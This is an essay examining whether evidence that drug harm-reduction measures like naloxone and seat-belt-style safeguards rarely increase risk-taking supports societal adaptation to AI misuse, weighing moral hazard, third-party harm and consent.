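# Where the drug harm-reduction analogy fails for societal adaptation to dangerous AI

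## The argument from drug policy

Harm reduction policies lower the damage from a risky activity without requiring people to stop it. The best-known examples are in drug policy, where health workers give clean needles and overdose antidotes to people who go on using drugs. Societal adaptation to AI is a newer but similar idea. Its advocates expect that some people will get hold of AI systems capable of serious harm whatever developers and regulators do, and they want to make companies, elections and power grids harder to damage when that happens. Both policies invite the objection that protecting people from a danger encourages it. Researchers have tested this objection in drug policy, and it has mostly not held up. Advocates of adaptation could therefore argue that it is probably wrong about AI too.

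### Clean needles and naloxone

The usual opposite of harm reduction is zero tolerance, which Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, describe as aiming to eliminate addictive behaviour altogether. Harm reduction gives that aim less priority and focuses on reducing the damage to health. Its wide range of measures includes supervised injection rooms, condom distribution and methadone for heroin users.

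Needle exchanges are the classic case of harm reduction. They give sterile needles to people who might otherwise share them and pass on HIV. *AI Security is Harm Reduction*, a short online essay, describes how one began in Philadelphia in the early 1990s, when the local chapter of the AIDS activist group Act Up started distributing needles at a long-standing drug corner. The law counted needles as drug paraphernalia, so arrests and a legal battle followed before the city got an exemption.

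The drug naloxone reverses opioid overdoses. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (2023) explains that somebody else usually has to give it, so take-home programmes supply and train drug users' family, friends and companions. Many American states have also passed naloxone access laws, which make the drug easier to obtain.

### Societal adaptation to AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they spread. They contrast it with capability restriction (their term is "capability-modifying intervention"), which limits what developers build, release or make accessible, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests. They want both, but argue that restriction alone becomes less feasible as training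 gets cheaper and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model without knowledge of virology is less help to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist fighting disease.

Their framework follows harm from AI along a chain of five steps, and their running example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to particular people:

- Development: a company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing text.
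- Diffusion: the model becomes available to various users.
- Use: a cybercriminal automates tailored messages with it, hoping to reach an arms manufacturer's confidential files.
- Initial harm: the messages work, and the criminal gets in.
- Impact: the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

Restriction acts on the development and diffusion of AI, and adaptation acts on what follows. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or less worthwhile. For example, the manufacturer keeps its employees' contact details out of reach, or the state credibly threatens criminals with punishment. *Defence* makes a phishing attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training, warnings on suspicious emails, or restricting the most sensitive files to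 very few people. *Remedy* limits the harm after a break-in. The company could, for instance, keep false and misleading documents among the real ones on its servers. For ordinary financial scams, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language version of the framework, suggests insurance or compensation for the victims.

Bernardi and colleagues define "defence" narrowly, but they note that other writers use the word for roughly all of adaptation. The broad sense is more convenient, so from here on "defence" means any adaptive measure outside the AI model that prevents, reduces or repairs harm.

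Adaptation and harm reduction overlap only in part. In the same scheme, a clean needle counts as defence in the narrow sense, since it prevents infection but not the injection, while naloxone is a remedy because it prevents death after an overdose has happened. Avoidance means trying to reduce the harmful activity itself, through criminal law if necessary, and has no counterpart in a needle exchange. This makes a good part of adaptation look more like crime prevention than like Act Up's work.

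### The moral-hazard objection

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears, or a safeguard reduces, part of the harm. Cawley and Dragone apply the idea to drugs using what economists call the shadow price, which is a drug's full cost to its user, including damage to health as well as money. Making a drug less harmful lowers its shadow price, so demand may rise as some users who would have quit continue and some people who had abstained out of fear start. The argument has also affected policy. According to a Cato Institute research brief, Maine's governor, Paul LePage, vetoed bills on naloxone access and on Good Samaritan protections (legal cover for people who seek help in an overdose), arguing that they would encourage drug use and hamper the police.

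A related effect is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which cancels some, all or more than all of its benefit. R Street Institute's *Reviewed Work* gives the example of drivers with all-wheel drive who take more chances in snow. People can become somewhat more reckless and still end up safer than before, so the response does net harm only if it is large enough to outweigh the measure's benefit.

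The objection to adaptation is that a society better able to absorb attacks gives everyone who builds, releases or uses dangerous AI less reason to be careful. Published versions of this worry tend to concern developers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging faster deployment of less mature systems. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. If an agent's mistakes are easy to undo, its developers may relax the check on whether its actions match what the user meant, leaving other people to deal with the constant repairs. Neither case is societal adaptation in the full sense, since the first concerns the racers' own investment in safety and the second concerns software recovery.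 But the same incentive could operate just as well when the protection comes from a hospital's backup power or a bank's fraud department.

Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their statement of the paper's possible adverse effects, where they write that adaptation should not give developers free rein to make risky deployment decisions. The warning matters because their definition of adaptation holds the development and spread of capabilities fixed. The definition works well for sorting measures into kinds, but it cannot settle the objection that development and spread will not stay fixed once the measures are in place.

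### The reply by analogy

A defender of adaptation can answer from the drug experience as follows.

1. Critics accused drug safeguards, such as clean needles and naloxone, of encouraging drug use.
2. Researchers looked for this effect and mostly did not find it.
3. Critics make the same accusation against defences against misused AI.
4. So policymakers can discount the accusation in the case of AI.

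LePage's vetoes are enough to illustrate Premise 1, which is a historical claim. Premise 2 needs evidence, and a good deal of it comes from the naloxone laws. States adopted these laws at different dates, so economists could compare the results.

On balance, that evidence is against a large moral-hazard effect, with one prominent dissent. A 2017 overview, *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits*, reports that studies of heroin users found no clear sign of risk compensation, and that overdose death rates fell in communities with naloxone programmes. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, associate the access laws with 9–10 percent fewer opioid deaths, though the result appears to come mainly from states that legislated before 2011. In the working-paper version, they also found no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers.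 Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) dissent in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, having found more opioid-related emergency visits and theft after the laws, no overall fall in deaths, and a 14 percent rise in deaths in the Midwest. Critics objected that the laws varied a great deal, that the study period was short, and that emergency visits should rise anyway, since people who receive naloxone are meant to go to hospital; Doleac and Mukherjee reanalysed parts of their work and stood by it, as Jan Greene reported in ACEP Now. The abstract of the journal version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), still reports increases in emergency visits and theft, with "no net measurable reduction" in deaths. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, disputed the data, the dates assigned to the laws and the statistical inference,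 and after corrections found no increase in emergency admissions. Other recent work also tends to count against the moral-hazard account. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* (2024) describes its results as consistent with earlier studies refuting the moral-hazard idea. The specialists in *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* (2022) did not think the laws by themselves affect how common opioid addiction is, and a review of the same year, *How do naloxone-based interventions work to reduce overdose deaths*, says the moral-hazard account fails to explain the circumstances in which it would operate.

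Even Doleac and Mukherjee's original finding would support the objection less than it seems to. Their 2018 paper names two ways naloxone could increase drug use. It could make each use less deadly and so more appealing, or it could keep alive people who then go on using. Only the first is moral hazard, since the second results from naloxone preventing deaths as intended. A rise in emergency visits could reflect either.

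Premise 2 therefore holds up fairly well for naloxone, but it does not hold for all safeguards. Cawley and Dragone model harm reduction by substitution, as when smokers turn to e-cigarettes or heroin users to methadone. They find that it can improve health or backfire, depending on how enjoyable the substitute is, how addictive it is, and how well it replaces the original. Naloxone differs from these substitutes because nobody takes it for pleasure. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, a pilot interview study named after a brand of the drug, every participant whom naloxone had revived described symptoms like severe withdrawal, and one called it the worst pain he had ever experienced. All the participants denied taking more risks because naloxone was available, although some supposed that other people might. A few people's reports of their own behavior are weak evidence, but the 2017 overview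 also offers naloxone's unpleasant effects as an explanation for the lack of increased risk-taking.

This exposes a gap between premises 3 and 4. The conclusion follows only if whatever held drug users back also holds back the people whose behaviour an AI defence might change, and the word "same" in premise 3 is too broad to establish that. Someone who takes a larger dose because naloxone is in the house still risks an overdose, which at best ends in a miserable revival. A company that releases a riskier model because hospitals have improved their security may face no comparable risk to itself.

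### Who has made the argument

This numbered version of the argument is mostly a reconstruction. The closest published argument seems to be *AI Security is Harm Reduction*, whose author works on making AI secure while disapproving of where AI development is heading. The essay predicts that companies will pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, whether or not anyone approves, and concludes that it might as well be secure. This is the "going to happen anyway" half of the case for needle exchange. The essay mentions the charge that activists condone the behaviour but cites no studies against it, and its remedy is a more secure AI system rather than societal adaptation. GARP, an association of financial risk managers, has published a call for "AI harm reduction programs" in finance that emphasises education and community involvement. Scientific American's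 *Harm Reduction Is the Best Approach for COVID and Drug Addiction* had already extended the comparison from drugs to the pandemic.

Advocates of adaptation have mostly looked elsewhere for precedents. Bernardi and colleagues compare it with adapting to climate change, which complements cutting emissions, and with the decline of pedestrian road collisions and of smoking in Britain. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for investing in resilience over restricting AI, and discuss nuclear weapons, the early internet and encryption. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on tobacco, oil, pesticides, building codes and seat belts. The moral-hazard objection also applies to road safety. Cawley and Dragone point out that the complaint about harm reduction is a version of the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that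 safer cars lead people to take more risks when driving.

A reconstruction is still worth testing. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that such comparisons can be useful even where the two cases differ, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. If the drug comparison fails at some point, the worry about AI defences needs its own evidence there.

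The analogy is most likely to fail because AI misuse involves more kinds of people. The objection to needle exchange mainly concerns one group, people who inject drugs or might start. A defence against AI misuse could change the behaviour of at least five parties, who differ in whether they choose the risk and how much of it they bear.

| Actor | In the spear-phishing example | Question to put |
|---|---|---|
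| User | An employee who lets the model handle work email | Do people use AI less carefully when a defence would soften the damage, and who suffers if they do? |
| Attacker | The criminal who automates the fraudulent messages | Does a defence discourage attacks, provoke more of them, or send them elsewhere? |
| Developer | The company that builds and releases the model | Does a developer release riskier models, or release them sooner, because others have prepared for misuse? |
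| Protected organisation | The arms manufacturer with its trained staff and email warnings | Does an organisation neglect its own precautions once it has a defence or insurance? |
| Government | The state that prosecutes phishing and regulates AI developers | Does a government that pays for defences put less effort into restricting dangerous capabilities? |

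## When protection leads people to take more risk

Even when risk compensation outweighs a safeguard's benefit, it matters who gets hurt. Someone who endangers only himself may still welcome the safeguard, but a pedestrian hit by a driver who takes more risks because of it gains nothing. A simple model of one person's choice shows how strong the response must be to cause net harm, and who is worse off as a result.

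### A model of the choice

Suppose a person decides how much of a risky activity to do, such as how much fast driving or how many injections. Call the amount a, and its benefit to that person B(a). Each unit of the activity causes expected harm h, and a safeguard removes a share s of it, leaving (1 − s)h. The person may feel only part of this remaining harm as a cost. That part is the *borne share*, λ (lambda), which runs from 0 to 1. The cost can reach the person through injury, liability, reputation or conscience. He or she then chooses a to maximise

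B(a) − λ(1 − s)h·a

The harm the person feels from each unit of the activity is q = λ(1 − s)h. As with a price, when q falls, the person does more of the activity, provided that each further unit is worth less to them than the one before.

Total harm is the harm left in each unit of activity times the number of units, or (1 − s)h·a, which equals q·a/λ for any λ above zero. The safeguard does not change λ, so total harm rises only if q·a rises. This requires activity to respond more than proportionally to its expected cost (an elasticity above one). If naloxone halved the risk of dying from a dose, drug users would have to take more than twice as many doses before deaths rose. If use rose but did not double, this would cancel only part of the benefit.

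In this invented example, activity follows a = 100 − 10q, which corresponds to a benefit of B(a) = 10a − a²/20, and the safeguard removes half the harm, so s goes from 0 to 0.5. The chooser's surplus is the benefit minus the cost they feel. In the middle row, half the harm is the chooser's own injury and half falls on strangers whom the chooser ignores.

| Who bears the harm | Felt cost per unit (q) | Activity (a) | Total harm | Harm to others | Chooser's surplus |
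|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser alone (λ = 1, h = 8) | 8 → 4 | 20 → 60 | 160 → 240 | none | 20 → 180 |
| Half the chooser, half others (λ = 0.5, h = 16) | 8 → 4 | 20 → 60 | 320 → 480 | 160 → 240 | 20 → 180 |
| Others alone (λ = 0, h = 8) | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 800 → 400 | 800 → 400 | 500 → 500 |

In the top row, the person who chose to triple the activity ends up better off with the safeguard, with a surplus of 180 instead of 20. The safeguard looks like a failure because harm rises by half, but all of that harm falls on the person who made the choice. The chooser in the middle row feels the same costs and makes the same choices, but strangers suffer 240 instead of 160 and gain nothing. In the bottom row, the chooser never felt any of the harm, so the safeguard gives them no reason to change, and the harm to others halves.

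Someone who adds up gains and losses might still approve of the middle row, where the chooser gains 160 and the strangers lose 80, but that depends on the numbers. If λ were 0.25 and h were 32, the chooser would feel and do the same, but the strangers' losses would rise by 240, from 480 to 720, which is more than the chooser's gain of 160. If λ reflects liability or conscience instead of the chooser's own injuries, other people suffer all the physical harm from the start.

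The danger to third parties therefore arises when people feel some, but not all, of the harm they do, though not in every such case. If h stays at 16 and λ falls to 0.25, the same safeguard reduces total harm from 960 to 640. The chooser now feels so little of the harm that activity is already at 60 before the safeguard, which therefore has less restraint to relax. Protection is most likely to backfire on others when the people protected were fairly careful because they feared the consequences. An AI laboratory that fears lawsuits and scandal could be in this position, and the economist Philip Trammell has modelled such a laboratory's choice. Criminals need a different analysis, because they profit from a successful attack and a defence reduces B as well as h.

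### People who endanger mainly themselves

As the top row illustrates, free protection cannot make people worse off if they bear all the harm and judge it correctly. They could carry on as before and be safer, so if they choose to do more of the activity, they must be better off still. A count of injuries or deaths is therefore not enough to show that a safeguard has made its users worse off.

Racing drivers come fairly close to this case, since they bear much of the danger themselves. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes of 1963–1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged, which corresponds to an elasticity of about one in the model. Drivers used the whole benefit of safer cars to drive faster or more daringly. This is presumably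 what they wanted, although in a race one driver's gain is partly another's loss.

The argument depends on the protection being free. Car buyers have to pay for compulsory safety equipment even if they don't want it. A blog post at Cafe Hayek (2006) objects that if drivers respond to unwanted safety equipment by driving just recklessly enough to cancel its benefit, the mandate achieves nothing and still costs money to enforce and comply with. A free naloxone kit imposes no such cost on the drug user.

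Misjudged risk is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose the person in the top row believes that a safeguard halves the harm when it does nothing. Activity rises from 20 to 60 as before, but the harm is now 480 instead of 240, and the true surplus falls from 20 to minus 60. Drug history has real cases of this. Cawley and Dragone recall that sellers first marketed heroin as a safe, non-addictive alternative to morphine, and OxyContin as a safer alternative to older opioid painkillers.

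Addiction weakens the argument in another way, because what addicts choose may be a poor guide to what is good for them. Economists call the resulting damage an *internality*, a harm that people do to themselves through temptation or lack of self-control. Cawley and Dragone model a person as two selves, an impulsive one that wants immediate gratification and a farsighted one that makes the decisions but finds resisting unpleasant. Temptation sometimes leads to more drug use, but if the drug is addictive enough, the farsighted self uses less of it than a person without temptation would, to avoid stronger cravings later. Cawley and Dragone also find that stronger temptation leaves fewer cases in which a less harmful substitute backfires. So although addiction means we shouldn't infer from increased drug use that users are better off, it doesn't give us a reason to expect safeguards to hurt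 them.

Few people bear the full cost of their own risks. Cawley and Dragone point out that in most countries public programmes and private insurers pay the majority of health care costs. A drug user who responds to a safeguard by taking more drugs may therefore leave other people paying for part of the resulting care, though the expense to each of them is much smaller than the harm of being hit by a car.

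### Why substitute drugs are a special case

In the λ model, a safeguard makes a given activity less harmful. Cawley and Dragone model substitutes, such as methadone and e-cigarettes, which work differently and backfire under conditions quite specific to substitutes.

The model builds on the economic theory of rational addiction, in which people consider future effects when planning their consumption. Past consumption adds to a stock of addiction, which makes the next dose more rewarding. Consumption and addiction also add to a stock of health damage. Both stocks shrink over time if the person stops. In the long run, a person uses the drug only if the pleasure of a first dose outweighs the money spent and the loss of future well-being combined.

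Suppose a substitute becomes available that does less damage per dose but adds to the same two stocks. People will adopt it only if the pleasure it gives covers its full price, and if they don't adopt it, nothing changes.

If people do adopt it, the result depends on its *addictiveness*. The substitute feeds the same stock of addiction as the original drug, and so it can increase the craving for both. Cawley and Dragone distinguish three levels for somebody who already uses the original drug:

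- With a mildly addictive substitute, the user takes less of the original drug, and health improves.
- With a moderately addictive one, the user still takes less of the original drug, but the damage from the substitute and the continuing addiction outweighs the gain, and health gets worse.
- With a highly addictive one, the user takes more of the original drug than before, and health gets worse on both counts.

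Abstainers who take up the substitute always end up less healthy, since they have no worse habit to give up. A highly addictive substitute can also lead them to the original drug, which is the "gateway" effect that opponents of vaping fear.

The remaining condition is *substitutability*, meaning how well the new product replaces the old one in the user's preferences. The better the substitute, the more addictive it can be before it does harm. Vaping seems to be on the safer side of at least one of these thresholds. Cawley and Dragone cite studies in which smoking increased when vaping became more expensive, and infer that vaping is mildly or moderately addictive in their sense. They also warn against judging too early, because use of both products can rise at first even when the user eventually gives up the original.

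A substitute "backfires" here if it worsens the user's health or increases use of the original drug. In the basic version of the model, which leaves out temptation, users are farsighted and could have declined the substitute, so even one that backfires doesn't make them worse off in their own judgment, as in the top row of the table.

Cawley and Dragone treat naloxone separately. It is an *antagonist*, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors instead of activating them, and abstainers in their model have no reason to take it. That is surely right, but it does not answer the moral-hazard objection, which is about people who take more heroin because naloxone is nearby. The λ model and the studies of naloxone laws are more relevant to that objection.

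None of the three conditions has a counterpart in a defence against attack. When an arms manufacturer trains its staff to spot fraudulent emails, the criminal who sends the emails does not consume the training. He can't enjoy it or become addicted to it, and he doesn't accept it as a substitute for the files he wanted to steal. Advocates of adaptation therefore can't rely on the hopeful result about mild substitutes, nor can critics rely on the gateway effect. The nearest thing to methadone in AI would be a restricted model good enough to keep people from seeking out an unrestricted one. But offering such a model is a decision about which capabilities to supply, so it belongs under capability restriction.

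### Pedestrians and seat belts

Driving is a better test of the danger to third parties, because drivers risk other people's lives along with their own. It also shows that a safeguard's effect depends on whom it protects. In the middle row of the table, each unit of activity causes 8 units of harm to the driver and 8 to strangers. A seat belt that halves the driver's injuries but does nothing for pedestrians lowers the harm the driver takes into account from 8 to 4. Activity then triples, which raises harm to others from 160 to 480. If the safeguard is instead a softer bumper that halves only pedestrians' injuries, a driver who ignores pedestrians drives as before, and harm to others falls from 160 to 80.

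Most defences against AI misuse resemble the bumper. A hospital's backup power protects its patients, not the company whose model helped an attacker cut the electricity. It can make that company less careful only to the extent that harm to patients affects the company, through lawsuits, bad publicity or conscience. Seat belts are a harsher test of risk compensation, because they don't protect pedestrians, who are in more danger if drivers become more reckless. If risk compensation seriously harms third parties anywhere, seat belts are a likely place to find it.

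Peltzman claimed in 1975 to have found this effect. He studied safety features that the American government made compulsory in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels among them. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without regulation, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate."

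Peltzman's breakdown of the deaths over time suggested that regulation had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. If so, drivers had given up part of their new safety by driving faster or more carelessly, and more pedestrians had died as a result. Peltzman later gave a somewhat different summary in an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He recalled that regulation caused more accidents but milder ones, leaving driver deaths unchanged, and he did not mention pedestrians.

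Other researchers soon criticised Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that some of his variables were arbitrary, that he omitted important factors, and that his equations were unstable when reconstructed. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) contrasted his conclusion with several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. After adjusting Peltzman's model to account for motorcycles and making other changes, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths and had not affected pedestrians. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found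 some, but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He still holds the theory, and he thinks his critics accept that people respond to safety rules and dispute only the size of the response. That seems a fair description of the dispute, and the size of the response also matters in the λ model.

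Better evidence came from seat-belt laws. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1983–1997. They separated deaths among car occupants from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts can affect the second group only by changing how other people drive, so a rise in their deaths would be evidence for Peltzman's theory.

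Simply comparing belt use and deaths across states is misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav made this comparison without allowing for lasting differences between states, higher belt use went with more deaths among pedestrians and other people outside cars. Some earlier researchers had taken similar results as support for Peltzman. But higher belt use also went with more deaths among car occupants, and it is hard to believe that seat belts caused those deaths.

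Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by studying how deaths changed when a law, rather than a dangerous road, caused people to buckle up. New York passed the first American seat-belt law in 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed during the period. The timing seems to have depended mostly on legislators' priorities and little on recent road deaths. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt (*primary* enforcement), and by about 11 if police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else (*secondary* enforcement).

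Each percentage point increase in seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save roughly 1,500–3,000 lives, well below the government's figure of 5,536. Cohen and Einav attribute this shortfall to the government's reliance on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, rather than to risk compensation. They found no statistically significant effect of belt use on people outside cars, on pedestrians alone, or on the number of accidents in the 17 states for which they had data.

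A finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out a small one, because only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with about 35,000 inside. In one version of the analysis, the estimated effect was a slight fall in deaths outside cars. In another, it was an increase about one-seventh as large as the number of lives saved inside cars, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a small decrease to an increase of roughly two-fifths of that number. These figures are strong evidence against Peltzman's claim that the response cancelled the whole benefit, but they don't exclude the possibility that belts shifted some risk onto pedestrians. In one specification, Cohen and Einav also found that laws with primary enforcement were associated with about 8 percent more deaths outside cars, which they could not explain. They doubted that risk compensation was the reason, since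 the result disappeared in another specification and did not fit their findings on belt use.

The main results have held up. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced them and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used a newer statistical method that avoids a bias in the older one when a law's effect varies between states or over time. Primary laws reduced deaths among car occupants by 5–9 percent, while secondary laws had a weaker effect that depended on the method. In the main analyses, none of the laws had a detectable effect on deaths outside cars. But when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, moving from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four specifications, which they describe as consistent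 with risk compensation.

Drivers did not respond to seat belts by taking enough extra risk to cancel the protection, and any harm to third parties was small enough to be hard to detect. This is good evidence against the view that people always offset added safety by taking more risk. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, who mainly risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation from misuse, rather than injury. Studies of drivers cannot measure how much less careful a company becomes when other people's defences make lawsuits and reputational damage less likely.

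## Consent and harm to others

When a safeguard leads people to take more risks with their own safety, its defenders can answer the moral objection by saying that those people chose the risk. The liberal case for harm reduction in drug policy relies on this answer. A company that releases a dangerous AI model or a criminal who misuses one cannot use the same defense, because most of the people they endanger had no say.

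### The liberal case for drug harm reduction

The liberal case starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote, as quoted in National Affairs' *The Case for Prohibiting Vice*, that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." McLeod (2025) divides the principle into two claims: that harm to others is a reason for coercion, which he considers plausible and fairly uncontroversial, and that there are no other reasons, which he considers implausible. A drug user who wants to be left alone needs the second claim, while restraining an attacker or a reckless AI developer requires only the first.

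Liberals have disagreed about intoxicants since Mill's time. According to *Liberal moralities and drug policy reform* (Nicholls, 2024), Mill opposed alcohol prohibition because it used force to protect people from themselves. Other liberals, such as T.H. Green, supported it because they thought alcohol undermined the capacity for rational choice.

Respect for choice explains why the state should leave drug users alone, but not why it should give them needles. Justifying that requires a duty to help. Ben-Meir, in *The moral case for harm reduction*, holds that we still owe care and safety to people who cannot or will not abstain, and should try to keep them alive. *Disgust or Dignity?* appeals to a duty to protect autonomy and dignity, a familiar one in medical ethics. Floris (2025), in *What Is the Point of Harm Reduction?*, bases the case on equality and compares harm reduction to offering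 a rope to somebody determined to cross a damaged bridge. Withholding the rope would show indifference to that person's safety, while offering it shows trust that they will use it sensibly.

The combined argument has four steps:

1. Adults may take risks with their own bodies.
2. So the state should not use force to stop them from taking drugs.
3. Other people still have a duty to help keep drug users alive.
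4. If this help leads some users to take more drugs, they are giving up some safety for something they value, so the increase is not a decisive objection.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 work only if the person at risk is also the person choosing, so a company can't use them to excuse releasing a riskier model. Step 3 has no such condition, because a duty to preserve life applies at least as strongly to people who did nothing to cause the danger, such as patients in a hospital whose power an attacker has cut. This makes the case for defending people against AI misuse stronger than the case for needle exchange, which some people oppose because they think drug users deserve what happens to them. Porter (2020), in *Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy*, replies that even people who think justice means giving people what they deserve should support harm reduction, because avoidable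 harm is a poor match for the wrong of using drugs. Advocates of AI defences don't need such a reply, since nobody thinks the patients deserve to be harmed.

*Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction* (Weinstock, 2020) offers a basis for harm reduction that depends less on who bears the risk. Reasonable people disagree about drug use, sex work and assisted dying. Weinstock thinks a state that respects both sides should stop trying to settle who is right and discuss how to reduce the harms instead. He prefers this argument to the one that prohibition is impossible or too costly to enforce, partly because his explains why harm reduction has limits. In his view, reasonable people can't disagree about female genital mutilation, so a society may keep prohibiting it even where prohibition has worse consequences than regulation would.

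Attackers and AI developers are in different positions under this test. No reasonable view justifies stealing a manufacturer's files, but reasonable people disagree about how quickly companies should release powerful models. That disagreement may be a reason to regulate developers rather than ban their work, although it doesn't entitle developers to decide the pace of release for everyone else.

### Risks imposed without permission

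Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release the company's GPT-5 model. Nobody could reliably estimate the chance of disaster from the release, and the possible benefits and losses were both far greater than in the taxi. The driver at least asked his passengers, while Altman, Häggström writes, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

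Häggström is worried about an AI system taking control from humans, and readers who doubt that GPT-5 could have done this will not accept his comparison as it stands. But his point about permission also applies to misuse. When criminals use a model to attack a company, the company's staff and customers have not agreed to the model's release either. In one way misuse is even harder to excuse, because the taxi driver would die along with his passengers, whereas an AI company usually suffers none of the direct damage from an attack that its model made possible.

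Lack of consent does not by itself make a risk unacceptable, since everyone imposes some risk on strangers without asking. Häggström accepts this, and says he would not object to a manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal accident. He doesn't say how much risk is too much, but he points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He also warns against judging releases one at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. If companies accepted that chance for each new model, and the risks were independent, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

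Developers can't practically get consent from everyone their AI might affect. Patients can refuse a treatment, but if everyone affected by a large engineering project could veto it, few such projects would go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks that anything less than a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore calls for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says we have none of this at present. Democratic consent is weaker than a patient's consent, because people who vote against a risk still have to live with it, but it would give the public some control over a choice that a few companies now make.

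Drug reformers often treat suppliers differently from users. Nicholls explains that liberal proposals for decriminalisation would end penalties for possessing and using drugs but keep punishing suppliers, partly on the grounds that suppliers are responsible actors, many of whom exploit their customers' demand. More radical reformers would stop policing supply as well. An AI developer resembles a supplier more than a user, so the liberal argument for leaving drug users alone is little justification for a risky release.

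### Drug use also harms other people

Drug use also harms people other than the user, so the contrast between drugs and AI is less sharp than this suggests. Needle exchange was a response to the AIDS epidemic. In the mid-1980s, Maia Szalavitz wrote in Scientific American, the places with the toughest drug laws and the fewest needles had the highest rates of AIDS, because people who couldn't get needles shared them. Someone infected by a shared needle could then infect a sexual partner who had never injected drugs. The activists and health officials who devised harm reduction argued that it would protect the wider public as well as drug users.

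Clean needles do nothing about some other harms of drug use. A parent's addiction can hurt a child, and neighbours may have to put up with theft and public injecting. If safeguards led to more drug use, these people would bear some of the harm without having chosen it. Doleac and Mukherjee reported one such harm, a rise in theft after naloxone laws, but their finding is disputed.

Not all advocates of harm reduction have relied on consent. Nicholls distinguishes those who claim services as a right from those who justify them by their results, such as lower costs to society. Hathaway thinks advocates have relied too much on evidence and should appeal openly to liberal principles and human rights. Anyone who justifies services by their results has to count the harm to families and neighbours as well as the benefit to users.

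A clean needle protects the person who uses it and makes that person less likely to infect others, so drug users have a selfish reason to accept a measure that also protects third parties. They may have unselfish reasons too. Szalavitz argues that even people addicted to heroin or methamphetamine will protect themselves and others if they have accurate information and the means to do so. By contrast, an attacker trying to black out a hospital wants its backup power to fail. An AI developer would presumably prefer the backup power to work, but gains much less from it than the patients do.

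### Addiction and partial consent

Addiction raises a different doubt about the liberal case, because it may make drug use less of a free choice. The legal scholar Andrew Koppelman argues that the right to direct our own lives presupposes "self-governing agents who really do make choices". The libertarian reviewer who quotes this passage for the Mises Institute thinks people should still be free to decide about drugs, as long as they don't violate anyone's rights.

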